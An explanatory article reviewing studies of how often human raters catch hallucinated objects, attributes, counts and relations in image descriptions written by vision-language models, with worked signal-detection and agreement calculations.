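# How well people detect hallucinated objects and attributes in image descriptions written by vision-language models

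## Hallucinated details in image descriptions and how detection is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. When asked to describe an image in detail, it writes a paragraph or more. One part of the model turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model then produces the description piece by piece, based on those numbers and the words already written. The description is fluent and mostly right, but it sometimes includes a detail that the image does not show, which researchers call a hallucination.

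Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied an early form of the problem in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. One captioning system described a woman talking on a phone "while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. Another caption mentioned a plate of broccoli and a fork, but the picture showed no fork. For that second picture, a model trained to name objects from images alone proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model that predicted the next word from the earlier words alone proposed fork, spoon and bowl. This suggests the caption included a fork mainly because the word was likely to follow the earlier ones.

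Later work widened the idea from objects to any detail. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as any content that the image contradicts or does not support. Under their guidelines for annotators (people who label model outputs, also called raters), "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, because nothing in it identifies the country. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background. Omissions do not count as hallucinations, though they may make a description poor.

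### Four kinds of error

In a hypothetical photograph of a kitchen, a white mug and a bowl with three lemons stand on a wooden table, and a cat sleeps on a chair to the left of the table. A VLM describes the scene in five sentences, and only the first is correct.

| Sentence in the description | What the photograph shows | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| A mug and a bowl stand on a wooden table. | The same | None |
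| A spoon lies next to the bowl. | No spoon | Invented object |
| The mug is blue. | A white mug | Attribute error |
| The bowl holds four lemons. | Three lemons | Count error |
| A cat sleeps on a chair to the right of the table. | The chair is on the left | Relation error |

An invented object is one that the description mentions but the image does not contain. An attribute error misstates a property of an object that is in the image, such as its colour, material or state. A count error gives the wrong number of visible things. A relation error misstates how objects are positioned or interact, such as whether one is left of, behind or holding another.

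Published classifications separate object, attribute and relation errors differently, so a published rate for "attribute errors" may include miscounts or misplacements. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) classes quantity as an attribute, along with colour and shape. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) groups the number of objects with object type instead. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks hallucinations word by word, classes a door wrongly placed at the left of the image as an attribute error, because it concerns one object, but a mirror wrongly placed above a sink as a relation error. Mickus and colleagues put wrong colours and wrong spatial relations in a single class.

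### Where people check descriptions

The most direct use of human checking is to build a labelled dataset. For *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers and reviewers labelled about 104,000 sentences as correct or incorrect, most of them from VLM descriptions of images. The team set aside a further group as unknown, for instance where an object was too small to recognise, and used the labels to test how well other models find hallucinations. If the human checkers miss a hallucination, the sentence is labelled correct, and a model that rightly flags it loses points.

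Raters also choose the better of two descriptions of the same image. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and use the scores to guide the VLM's training. If a rater overlooks an error, the training may not penalize it.

Automatic metrics also depend on people to supply the reference labels and spot-check the results. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, compares the objects mentioned in a caption with a list of objects in the image. It gives the share of mentioned objects that are absent and the share of sentences that mention an absent object. The list covers 80 kinds of object and combines human labels for the image with captions that people wrote for it. Using only one of these sources made the hallucination rates too high, because caption writers leave out many things they can see, and the object labels include "dining table" but not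 the coffee tables and side tables that people also call tables. Rohrbach and colleagues also compared CHAIR with human preferences between captions, a check that depends on how well those people judge captions.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a rater compares 100 sentences with their images, and ten of the sentences are wrong. The rater flags nine sentences, six of which are wrong.

| | Rater flags it | Rater passes it | Total |
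|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence is wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sentence is right | 3 | 87 | 90 |

Suppose a rater checks 100 sentences, 10 of which contain an error. The rater marks 6 of those 10 as errors, along with 3 of the 90 correct sentences. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the rater marks, which here is 60%. The four errors left unmarked are misses. The three correct sentences marked as errors are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is 3 out of 90, or 3.3%. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are right, which is 6 plus 87 out of 100, or 93%.

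When only one sentence in ten contains an error, a rater can score 93% accuracy while missing four in ten errors. A rater who flagged nothing would still score 90%. Both scores are high because prevalence, the share of items that contain an error, is low. Accuracy then depends mostly on how the rater judges error-free sentences.

Real prevalence is often in this range, but it depends on the model and just as much on whether errors are counted by sentence or by description. Saito and colleagues found errors in 6.5% of sentences by GPT-5, a model from 2025, 7.6% of those by Google's Gemini-3-Pro, and 26.6% of those by the older ShareGPT captioner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, counted whole descriptions by Gemini-3-Pro, with different images and longer texts, and found at least one error in 26% of those of nature scenes and 90% of those of film posters. Part of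 the difference arises because a description has several sentences, any of which can be wrong. If 7.6% of sentences contain errors and the errors occur independently, about a third of five-sentence descriptions contain at least one.

Machine-learning papers usually call the detection rate "recall". They pair it with precision, the share of flags that are right (6 out of 9, or 67%, for this rater). They often combine the two into a single score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. This rater's F1 is 0.63. These measures suit span annotation, in which raters mark the exact words that are wrong, because they don't require a count of correct spans. A false-alarm rate does, and a paragraph has no obvious number of correct spans unless someone first divides the text into sentences, claims or words.

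### Sensitivity and threshold

A detection rate on its own is easy to misread, since a rater who flags every sentence catches every error. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separately measures how well a rater distinguishes errors from correct details and how readily they flag something as an error.

The theory assumes that each sentence leaves the rater with some degree of suspicion. Wrong sentences raise more suspicion on average than right ones, but both vary, and the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The rater flags whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. With H for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the two measures are:

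d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. It measures how well the rater can tell wrong sentences from right ones, and a d' of 0 means the rater is guessing. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, explains that a positive c means a leaning towards "no", which in this task means letting sentences pass.

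For the rater above, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.033) is −1.83, which gives a d' of about 2.1 and a c of about 0.8. The rater can tell the sentences apart fairly well but flags one only when strongly suspicious. If the threshold moved to the neutral point (c = 0) and d' stayed the same, detection would rise from 60% to about 85%, and false alarms would rise from 3.3% to about 15%. Accuracy would fall from 93% to about 85%, so ranking raters by accuracy would favor the one who misses more errors.

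The formulas assume bell curves of equal width and one yes-or-no verdict per item. They fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This can easily happen when a cautious rater has no false alarms in a small batch. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, an experiment on mental imagery, handles extreme values by adding 0.5 to the relevant count.

### What agreement measures

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which sentences are wrong. Annotation projects often lack this information, but they can report agreement, which is how often raters give the same label.

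Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, since two raters who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their usual rate. Suppose a second rater also flags nine of the 100 sentences, six of which the first rater flagged too. The two disagree on six sentences, so Po is 0.94. Pe is 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.84, which gives a kappa of 0.63.

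Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle any number of raters and missing labels, and in this case it is 0.64. Mickus and colleagues use its free-marginal form to measure whether annotators agree that a text contains a hallucination. This form treats every label as equally likely, rather than estimating chance from the labels the raters gave. With two labels, it reduces to one minus twice the share of disagreements, which gives 0.88 here. The same ratings therefore give a coefficient of 0.63 or 0.88, depending on the formula.

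When errors are rare, raters can agree on almost everything and still have a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up about 60% of cases, and in VLM descriptions "correct" is often near 90%. The same pattern appears in *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images, where two annotators agreed on 96.0% of images but alpha was only 0.562. Mickus and colleagues chose the free-marginal form of kappa because their samples had different error rates by design. They obtained 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers to questions about images and 0.57 for answers in which human writers had deliberately put an error. These values mean that two annotators gave the same verdict on about 70% of the random answers and somewhat under 80% of the human-written ones.

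These coefficients measure agreement between raters, not the share of errors they detect. If the second rater in the example flagged exactly the same nine sentences as the first, kappa and both forms of alpha would be 1, the best possible value, even though both raters would have marked four of the ten errors as correct. This can happen when both raters skip the background of a picture. Conversely, two raters who each catch six of the ten errors, with only two in common, agree poorly but together find all ten. High agreement shows that raters apply the same standard, but that standard may lead them to miss the same errors.

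Some projects report both accuracy and agreement among annotators. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), a study of text without images, the majority vote of outside annotators matched the researchers' own hallucination labels in 90% of cases, while alpha among the annotators was 0.60. The 90% is accuracy across all cases, so it doesn't measure how many of the hallucinations the annotators caught.

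### Finding out where the errors are

To measure detection, a researcher needs reference labels more accurate than those of the raters being tested. One option is adjudication, a closer second check that settles doubtful or disputed labels. Its value depends on which items are checked again. Saito and colleagues reviewed a sentence themselves if one trusted annotator or any two annotators had marked it as incorrect, and they also settled ambiguous cases. In *AnimalFarm*, a third annotator judged only the 4.0% of images on which the first two disagreed. Both rules work well for removing false alarms and settling disputes, but they don't lead to a review of errors that everyone missed in the first round.

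A random audit can uncover such errors because it includes items that nobody flagged. Saito and colleagues re-examined 539 labelled sentences and found 97% of the labels correct, which leaves about 16 mistaken labels. If the sample had the dataset's average prevalence of about 16%, about 87 of its sentences were labelled "incorrect". In that case, the 97% is consistent with the annotation having caught anywhere from about 84% of the real errors, if all 16 mistakes were overlooked errors, to all of them, if all 16 were false alarms.

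The other option is to plant errors: take a description believed to be correct, change some details and count how many changes the raters mark. Researchers then know where the planted errors are, though the description may contain others. Planted errors also may not be as hard to find as natural ones. To make theirs harder, Wang and colleagues had one model alter facts in descriptions that annotators had already corrected. A second model, which received only the text, tried to spot the alterations, and the team discarded those it found and repeated the process. The surviving errors were still far easier for VLMs to locate than real ones. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, reached an F1 of 0.45 on planted errors and 0.07 on real ones.

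Some of that gap may come from the labels, since a model loses precision when it flags a real error that the annotators missed. The comparison also included only models, so it does not show whether people find planted errors easier to detect. Still, it is a reason to suspect that detection rates measured on planted errors are somewhat high.

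## How often people catch errors that are known to be there

Four studies gave people sentences about images, and the researchers already knew where the errors in the sentences were. In three of the studies, a person working alone caught at most about nine in ten errors. The fourth used finer details and a 15-second limit, and the rate was probably lower, between 49% and 85%. Some of these figures appear in the papers. The others are calculated from published results and depend on assumptions given below.

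### One swapped noun in a short caption

The oldest of the four studies, *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2017), has the simplest design. It uses MS-COCO, a public collection of photographs with at least five human-written captions each. To create a dataset called FOIL-COCO, the researchers swapped one noun per caption for a related one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle" or "dog" for "bird". They only swapped a noun if at least two captions of the same photograph mentioned it, which favours prominent objects. The replacement could not be among the objects labelled in the image, so the errors are invented objects. Where several swaps were possible, the researchers kept the one that a captioning model rated most likely.

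To measure human performance, the team recruited 738 native English speakers through the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower. Each person judged four image-caption pairs, which gave three judgements for each of the 984 pairs. The raters decided whether each caption was correct and marked the mistake if they thought it was wrong. The published percentages are consistent with 493 captions with a swapped noun and 491 originals, so about half of the captions were wrong.

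At least two of the three raters were right on 914 pairs (92.89%), and all three were right on 751 (76.32%). The last column of the table shows the majority figure calculated as if raters made their mistakes independently.

| Captions | All three raters right | At least two right | At least two right, if raters err independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped noun | 78.90% | 94.52% | 98.4% |
| Original | 73.73% | 91.24% | 97.4% |
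| All | 76.32% | 92.89% | 97.9% |

If each rater is right with probability p and the raters make mistakes independently, all three are right with probability p³. For the swapped captions, p³ is 0.789, so p is 0.924. The probability that at least two are right is then p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 0.984.

The majority vote caught 94.5% of the 493 swaps and passed 27, whereas about 8 would have passed if raters made mistakes independently. The misses therefore cluster, with several raters overlooking the swap in some captions and almost nobody overlooking it in others. If the platform assigned raters at random, differences in skill would not produce this pattern, because careless raters would be spread across all the captions. The cause is more likely to be the captions and images themselves. Adding a second and third rater and taking the majority vote therefore removes fewer misses than independence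 would predict.

Clustering also makes the cube root a poor estimate of how often one rater catches a swap, so it is better to count the correct verdicts. All three raters caught 389 of the 493 swaps, exactly two caught another 77, and one or none caught the remaining 27. The average rater caught between 89.3% of the swaps, if no one caught any of those 27, and 91.1%, if one rater caught each of them. The same method gives a false-alarm rate of between 11.7% and 14.6% for the original captions.

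Some of these mistakes were not really the raters' fault. Shekhar and colleagues looked at the captions that all three raters got wrong. Nearly all the original captions that all three rejected contained an error, such as "motorcycle" for a bicycle. Raters also rejected an original with a typing error, "a drown and white dog". Counting these rejections as false alarms therefore overstates the false-alarm rate. Some of the swaps that all three accepted are debatable too. One caption placed a cat "next to an opened keyboard" where the original had a laptop, and an open laptop does have a keyboard. Another replaced "orange" with "banana" to give "Blue and banana large birds on tree with metal pot", which is odd English, but a reader can take "banana" as a colour.

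In a separate test, raters had to find the wrong word. Among the swapped captions that raters had correctly rejected, a majority identified the swapped word in 97.0% of cases, and all three did in 73.6%. A majority therefore both noticed and located the error in about 92% of all swaps (94.5% × 97.0%). People who rejected a caption had usually seen the actual error.

However, the wording of the captions alone reveals many of the errors. In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained simple classifiers on the same data. One that received only the list of words in each caption classified 89.33% of the captions correctly. When the researchers added the number of objects of each kind in the image, accuracy rose to 96.45%, above the 92.89% of the human majority. With the image information alone, accuracy was 50%, which is chance. The swapped word was the one that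 mattered most to the text-only classifier in 96.56% of cases.

Shekhar and colleagues had tried to prevent this by using different word pairs for training and testing, and their own text-only model reached just 55.62%. The later result shows that the data still contained a regularity, and they acknowledged the bias when Madhyastha and colleagues contacted them.

The raters may not have used the same clue. The classifier learned from about 300,000 captions, whereas each rater saw only four, too few to learn which nouns tend to be swapped in. But a phrase like "person on ball on sidewalk" sounds wrong even without the photograph, and can prompt a reader to check it against the image. The study had no group that judged the captions without the images, so it can't show how much this helped. The 90% is best read as a detection rate for errors that people can sometimes notice from the text as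 well as by checking the image.

### Sentences judged from memory, with brain recordings

People wrote FOIL-COCO's captions, whereas *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested errors made by a VLM. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small open model from 2025, and the images came from AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 pictures labelled for hallucination tests. The team chose 60 images whose descriptions contained a hallucination. From each description they took one sentence with a clear error and one they had verified as correct, 120 in total. They also had GPT-4 check that no sentence contradicted general knowledge, so that participants would need the image to find the error.

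The 27 participants were 19 to 30 years old, and most were students. They saw each image for six seconds. The image then disappeared, a cross appeared for one second, and the sentence followed one word at a time, at 750 milliseconds a word. Participants then answered whether the sentence matched the image, a question they knew was coming. Raters in annotation projects can normally look back at the image, but these participants could not, so the task tested memory as well as perception.

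On average, participants judged 84.29% of the sentences correctly, with individual scores ranging from 71% to 93% (85 to 112 out of 120). Zhu and colleagues sorted the errors into three types and found accuracies of 90.88% for relations, 89.30% for entities (mostly invented or misnamed objects) and 86.18% for attributes, which here include counts and actions. The differences between types were not statistically significant.

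All three figures are higher than the overall accuracy of 84.29%, so participants must have done worse on the correct sentences. Weighting the three types by their number of errors gives an average detection rate of about 88%. Half of the sentences were correct, so accuracy on those must have been about 80%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 20%. The team does not report the 80% figure, and the calculation assumes that the three accuracies refer only to sentences with errors.

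In signal detection terms, the participants had a sensitivity (d') of about 2.0 and a threshold (c) of about −0.2. The negative threshold means that they leaned slightly towards calling a sentence wrong. That makes sense in a memory task, because someone who cannot recall a red cup may conclude that there wasn't one.

While participants read, the team recorded their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp. They averaged the response to each kind of word over seven regions of the scalp and four time windows, and compared three groups:

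- wrong words in sentences that the participant rejected (caught errors);
- wrong words in sentences that the participant accepted (missed errors);
- words in correct sentences that the participant accepted.

Caught errors produced larger responses than correct words in all four windows, starting with the window from 50 to 120 milliseconds after the word appeared. They also produced larger responses than missed errors in every window except the one from 280 to 550 milliseconds, which researchers associate with fitting a word's meaning into its context. Responses to missed errors did not differ significantly from responses to correct words in any of the 28 combinations of region and window.

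Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in a second analysis, in which they trained classifiers to distinguish the groups using the EEG signal. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Chance is 0.5. On whole sentences from a person whose data was not used in training, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.98 for caught errors against correct text, and between 0.54 and 0.57 for missed errors against correct text.

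In these recordings, a missed error looks much like a correct word. Participants who missed an error may never have registered a conflict, rather than noticing one and dismissing it. This is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that no differences were found, and the experiment could easily have missed small ones. The team estimates that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations or more. If participants caught 88% of the 60 errors, each of them missed only about seven, so the average response to missed errors is based on very few words per person. The classifiers had the same shortage of examples.

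The data from 280 to 550 milliseconds are inconclusive. Caught and missed errors did not differ significantly in this window, so Zhu and colleagues suggest that participants may have registered the conflict subconsciously even when they answered wrongly. But missed errors did not differ significantly from correct words either, so the response to them could lie anywhere between the responses to caught errors and to correct words. In several regions, the difference between caught and missed errors fell just short of significance.

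The recordings also don't show why a person missed an error. The researchers grouped participants by their own answers, so a strong response might lead to detection, follow from it, or accompany closer attention. Participants who never looked at the object, looked but forgot, or didn't compare the word with the picture would all be in the same group.

### Errors written by people among model outputs

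In the third study, raters worked at their own pace with the image in view. Mickus and colleagues, whose definition of a hallucination appears in the previous section, built SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images. The answers are divided equally between Chinese, English, French and Italian, and five VLMs wrote 18,400 of them. The team chose half of these at random and used a judge model, Google's Gemma 3, to preselect answers for the other half to get more of the rarer kinds of error.

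People wrote 400 of the remaining 1,600 answers. The team produced the rest by machine-translating those 400 into the other three languages and correcting the translations by hand. The writers had to imitate the style of a VLM and include exactly one type of mistake: something invented, something misdescribed, misread text or a wrong count. In its guidelines, the team asked for mistakes that a reader could discover from the image without a web search. The mistakes did not have to concern the main subject, and the team suggested background objects and spatial relations as possible targets.

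Mickus and colleagues recruited 12 raters per language, mostly European university students, one of whom dropped out. Three raters checked each answer. After a briefing and some practice items, each rater had a month to check about 1,250 answers and was paid roughly €15 an hour. Raters marked the smallest stretch of text that would need to change, and they could go back and revise their marks on earlier answers.

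In the paper, two raters judging whether a human-written answer contained any hallucination disagreed 21.5% of the time, which corresponds to the agreement coefficient of 0.57 mentioned in the previous section. Raters disagreed more often on model outputs, 27% of the time on preselected answers (a coefficient of 0.46) and 29.5% on random ones.

For the human-written answers, rater agreement sets an upper limit on detection, because each answer is supposed to contain an error. Whenever two raters disagree, one of them has missed it. When three raters split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so disagreement in 21.5% of pairs means that about 32% of the answers split the raters and about 68% had a unanimous verdict. In the best case, every unanimous verdict is right and the majority is right in every split. The average rater then detects the error in 68% plus two thirds of 32% of the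 answers, or about 89%.

A formula gives nearly the same limit. If every error is equally easy to catch and each rater independently catches it with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.785 gives a p of about 0.88. If some errors are harder to catch than others, as FOIL-COCO found, the average catch rate must be below 88% to produce the same agreement.

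How much lower depends on how many errors all three raters missed, since a unanimous miss counts as perfect agreement. If raters unanimously missed one answer in ten, the 89% would fall to 79%, and the agreement coefficient would still be 0.57. Raters certainly missed some errors. When Mickus and colleagues compared the raters' labels with the writers' intentions, the two main departures were that raters marked nothing and that they confused invented and misdescribed things. The team attributes the disagreement partly to the subjective nature of hallucinations, and adds that there are limits to how subtle a judgement annotators can be expected to make.

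The calculation may also overestimate how often raters found the planted error, because presence agreement counts a mark anywhere in the answer. A rater who missed the error but flagged a harmless phrase would still count as having found a hallucination.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often raters mark nothing in an answer. It describes a competition in which 27 teams built automatic detectors and tested them on part of SHEEP. Between 15.5% and 25.5% of the test answers, depending on the language, had no mark from any rater. A third of the test answers were written by humans and the rest by VLMs, so the unmarked ones include an unknown mixture of correct model answers and answers with errors that all three raters missed.

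The competition also gives evidence on whether invented errors can substitute for real ones. Vázquez and colleagues ranked the detectors separately on human-written answers and on randomly chosen model answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.58 to 0.91, depending on the language and the score. A detector that does well on human-written errors tends to do well on natural ones, though its rank can shift a lot. Nobody has made the same comparison for the human raters in SHEEP, so we don't know how often they miss natural errors.

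The human-written errors seem to have been easier to catch. Raters agreed on them more often, and Gemma 3 did better on them. Mickus and colleagues had this model assign one of six labels to each answer: four specific types of error, "other" or "no hallucination". They counted its label as correct if at least one of the three raters had chosen the same one. Gemma 3 was right on 66.4% of the human-written answers and on between 45.9% and 57.4% of the answers by each of the five VLMs. On answers it had produced itself, it was right 54.3% of the time.

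This scoring rule is generous because the model's label counts as right if it matches any rater's. If two raters marked an error and the third overlooked it, both the correct type and "no hallucination" would count as right. The 66.4% is therefore not the model's detection rate for planted errors. When used as a preselector, the model also flagged many answers in which raters found nothing, and it missed many of the hallucinations that raters found in the random sample.

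The higher agreement on human-written answers also calls for caution, because the agreement coefficient varied more between the VLMs that wrote the model outputs, from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma 3, than between the human-written, preselected and random answers. It also ranged from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese. Raters may find it easier to agree on a single deliberate mistake than on a long answer that is vaguely wrong in several places.

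### Finer details and a 15-second limit

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, aimed to separate errors that people notice from errors that they don't. They also used AMBER images, but asked a VLM for exhaustive descriptions that covered materials, colour shades, exact counts and small background objects. They instructed the model to make "bold inferences" about anything unclear and never to answer that it did not know. The team then prepared short statements from its output, each either fully correct or wrong in exactly one word, and had experts verify them.

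Forty volunteers aged 18 to 60 judged the statements in online questionnaires, with five people per item. They had to identify the wrong word, or leave the item blank if they found none. The questionnaire moved on automatically after 15 seconds. This is a stricter test than the yes-or-no verdict in the EEG study, because suspecting an error without identifying the word doesn't count as catching it.

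Pang and colleagues called an error obvious if at least four of the five people located it. They called it elusive if no more than two did, or if three did but the median response took longer than 12 seconds. The final dataset has 351 obvious and 219 elusive errors, so 38% are elusive. It leaves out errors that three people located with a median response time of 12 seconds or less.

These categories imply that the average detection rate over the 570 errors was between 49% and 85%. The upper limit assumes that everyone found every obvious error and three in five people found each elusive one. The lower limit assumes that only four in five people found each obvious error and nobody found the elusive ones. The true average is probably well inside this range, because presumably no more than two people found most of the elusive errors, and at least one person must have found some of them. If no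 elusive error was found by more than two people, the upper limit would be 77%. Including the omitted cases, at 60% each, could not push the average outside the range.

Statements about one image of a boat contained both kinds of error. All five people noticed that the sky was not cloudless, but only one noticed that the boat was not made of wood. The median response to the statement about wood took 2.3 seconds, and most people had more than 12 seconds left, so the time limit can't explain why the others missed the error. They seem to have accepted the statement without looking closely. Some other elusive errors involve fine distinctions, such as a black knit cap described as a black beret, so a rater might see the hat clearly and still accept the word.

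Pang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, and readers can't calculate one from the published numbers. At five per item, the 4,470 responses cover only 894 of the dataset's 1,259 items, so at least some of the 689 correct statements cannot have had five judgements. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't separate the volunteers' sensitivity from their threshold for reporting an error. Some misses may come from volunteers who doubted an item but left it blank because they couldn't settle on a word in time.

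The gap between this study and FOIL-COCO is still large. Only 27 of the 493 swapped nouns in FOIL-COCO, or 5.5%, were missed by a majority of raters, compared with more than a third of the errors that Pang and colleagues kept. The content of the errors is an obvious possible explanation, though the studies also differ in other ways, including the time limit, the language and how Pang's team selected its items. A prominent animal of the wrong species is hard to overlook, but few people would check what a boat is made of unless prompted.

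### Why these conditions probably flatter raters

The high rates come from tasks that are easier than ordinary annotation in several ways. The simplest effect to estimate is that of the larger share of wrong items. Half of the items in FOIL-COCO and the EEG study contained an error, as did nearly all of those in the human-written part of SHEEP, though raters saw these among model outputs. When errors are this common, it is reasonable to flag anything doubtful. The FOIL-COCO figures correspond to a sensitivity of about 2.4 and a threshold close to neutral.

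Saito and colleagues found that 7.6% of Gemini-3-Pro's sentences were wrong. If a rater with FOIL-COCO's rates, 90% detection and 13% false alarms, checked 1,000 sentences with that error rate, they would catch 68 of the 76 errors but also flag about 120 correct sentences, so nearly two out of three flags would be mistaken. The people running an annotation project would probably not accept this for long, and their raters would learn to flag only what they were sure of.

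That caution would make them miss more errors even if they saw just as well as before. The hypothetical rater in the previous section had a sensitivity of 2.1, almost the same as the participants in the EEG study, but a cautious threshold of 0.8. That rater caught 60% of the errors, while the EEG participants caught about 88%. With the same cautious threshold, the EEG participants would have caught about 59%, and FOIL-COCO's raters about 66%. These figures are illustrations, because none of these studies measured the threshold of raters checking modern VLM descriptions. They show that people who catch nearly 90% of errors in a test where half the items are wrong could catch far fewer in practice.

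The length of the description also matters. A FOIL-COCO caption is a single short sentence with at most one planted error, and the EEG study showed each word by itself for three quarters of a second, so participants could hardly skip one. A detailed VLM description is at least a paragraph long, and each sentence may mention several objects, colours and positions. A rater has to choose which of these to check against the image, and may skip the background.

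The errors were also clearer than many natural ones. Shekhar and colleagues chose prominent objects, Zhu and colleagues picked sentences that were plainly wrong, and the writers for SHEEP had to make their mistakes discoverable. Errors about materials or half-hidden objects are less likely to meet such criteria. Pang and colleagues deliberately collected finer details, and most people missed many of them.

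Finally, the people in all four studies knew that their task was to find errors. A rater choosing the better of two descriptions may focus on style or completeness instead, and someone just reading a description has even less reason to check each claim.

Some of the conditions made errors harder to catch. The EEG study took the image away, Pang and colleagues allowed only 15 seconds, and FOIL-COCO used crowd workers who judged only four captions each and had little time to get used to the task. A trained rater with the image in view and no time limit could do better on the same errors. But SHEEP's raters had those advantages, and they still disagreed often enough that their average can't have been above about 89%. None of the four studies tested people on the same errors under both easy and realistic conditions, so the size of the net effect is still an estimate.

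## How annotation projects find hallucinations and how many they miss

In an annotation project, people label descriptions that a VLM wrote on its own. Nobody knows beforehand where the errors are, so it is hard to measure what share of them the annotators find. The projects publish how they collected their labels, and a few also checked a sample of those labels, which gives some idea of how many errors the annotators missed.

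How much a missed error matters depends a lot on what the rater has to record. In the kitchen description from the first section, four of the five sentences are wrong. Suppose a rater notices the invented spoon and the wrong colour of the mug, but overlooks the extra lemon and the cat on the wrong side of the table. If the task is to say whether the description contains a hallucination, the rater's answer is still right. If the task is to judge each sentence, the rater has caught two of the four errors. If the task is to correct the description, the new version still has the extra lemon and the misplaced cat, and a developer may train a model on it as an example of a good description.

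### One verdict for the whole description

Some projects label the parts of a description and derive the overall verdict from those labels. For MHaluBench, the test set in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT split each answer into segments and then into single claims. Three annotators with graduate-level qualifications independently labelled each claim, marking it as hallucinatory if it conflicted with the image or with world knowledge. An answer counted as hallucinatory if it contained at least one such claim. If ChatGPT left out a claim, the annotators could not label it separately.

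A rater can correctly reject a description as a whole while missing most of its errors. If a rater catches each error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one of n errors is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A rater who catches 60% of errors would then reject 60% of the descriptions with one error, 84% of those with two and 94% of those with three.

This helps more with older models, which made many errors per description, than with newer ones. If 7.6% of sentences are wrong, as in Gemini-3-Pro's descriptions, and errors occur independently, about 85% of five-sentence descriptions with any errors have only one wrong sentence. False alarms also accumulate over a description, so a rater who wrongly flags 3.3% of correct sentences would reject about 15% of five-sentence descriptions that have no errors.

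### Marking the wrong words

Span annotation keeps more information than a single verdict. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced an early large example, M-HalDetect. It contains 16,000 descriptions, four for each of 4,000 COCO photographs, written by InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023. A rater saw each photograph with its four descriptions and labeled spans of text as "Accurate", "Inaccurate" or "Analysis", which covered interpretation that the image can't confirm. The rater could use a fourth label, "Unsure", as a last resort.

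To make the work easier, the team let raters leave a few words unmarked in sentences with many segments, and counted unmarked words as accurate. Raters sometimes skipped punctuation, connecting words and openings such as "The image features", which does no harm. But an error that a rater overlooked is also labeled "Accurate", just like a detail that a rater checked and found correct.

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained InstructBLIP to make stretches of text labelled "Accurate" more likely and those labelled "Inaccurate" less likely. If a stretch labelled "Accurate" contains a hallucination, this method makes the model more likely to produce the hallucination.

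Ten raters labelled the descriptions, or 1,600 each if every description had one rater. They first had to pass a training course with at least 85% accuracy on example tasks. If about 30% of the text in those tasks was hallucinatory, as in InstructBLIP's output, a rater could miss half of the errors (15 of every 30) and still pass. The team does not report how often raters agreed or how much the labelling cost.

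Raters could mark part of a sentence as inaccurate, but few sentences were only partly inaccurate, so in most cases their marks gave about the same information as one verdict per sentence.

In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) had raters mark single words. Their test set, HAT, has 490 captions of COCO photographs by four captioning systems. The rater clicks every noun, adjective, verb or number that the image does not necessarily support, or chooses "Caption is correct". If the caption mentions three roses and the image shows two, the rater clicks "three". Judging from the scores the team published for a trivial baseline, 135 of the 400 captions in the main test portion, about a third, have at least one marked word.

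The team first collected labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, but found the quality too low. They then trained experts to detect hallucinations and used the experts' ratings for the test captions. This is direct evidence that ordinary crowd labels can be too poor for this task, but it doesn't show how many errors the crowd missed or whether missed errors were the main problem.

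The instructions for HAT also have a gap. They ask raters to mark nouns, adjectives, verbs and numbers, but a relation error is often in a preposition such as "on" or "behind". A rater who followed the instructions exactly would have had no obvious word to click. Raters could still mark these errors, and in one published example they marked a cat's position "on top of a small chair" as wrong.

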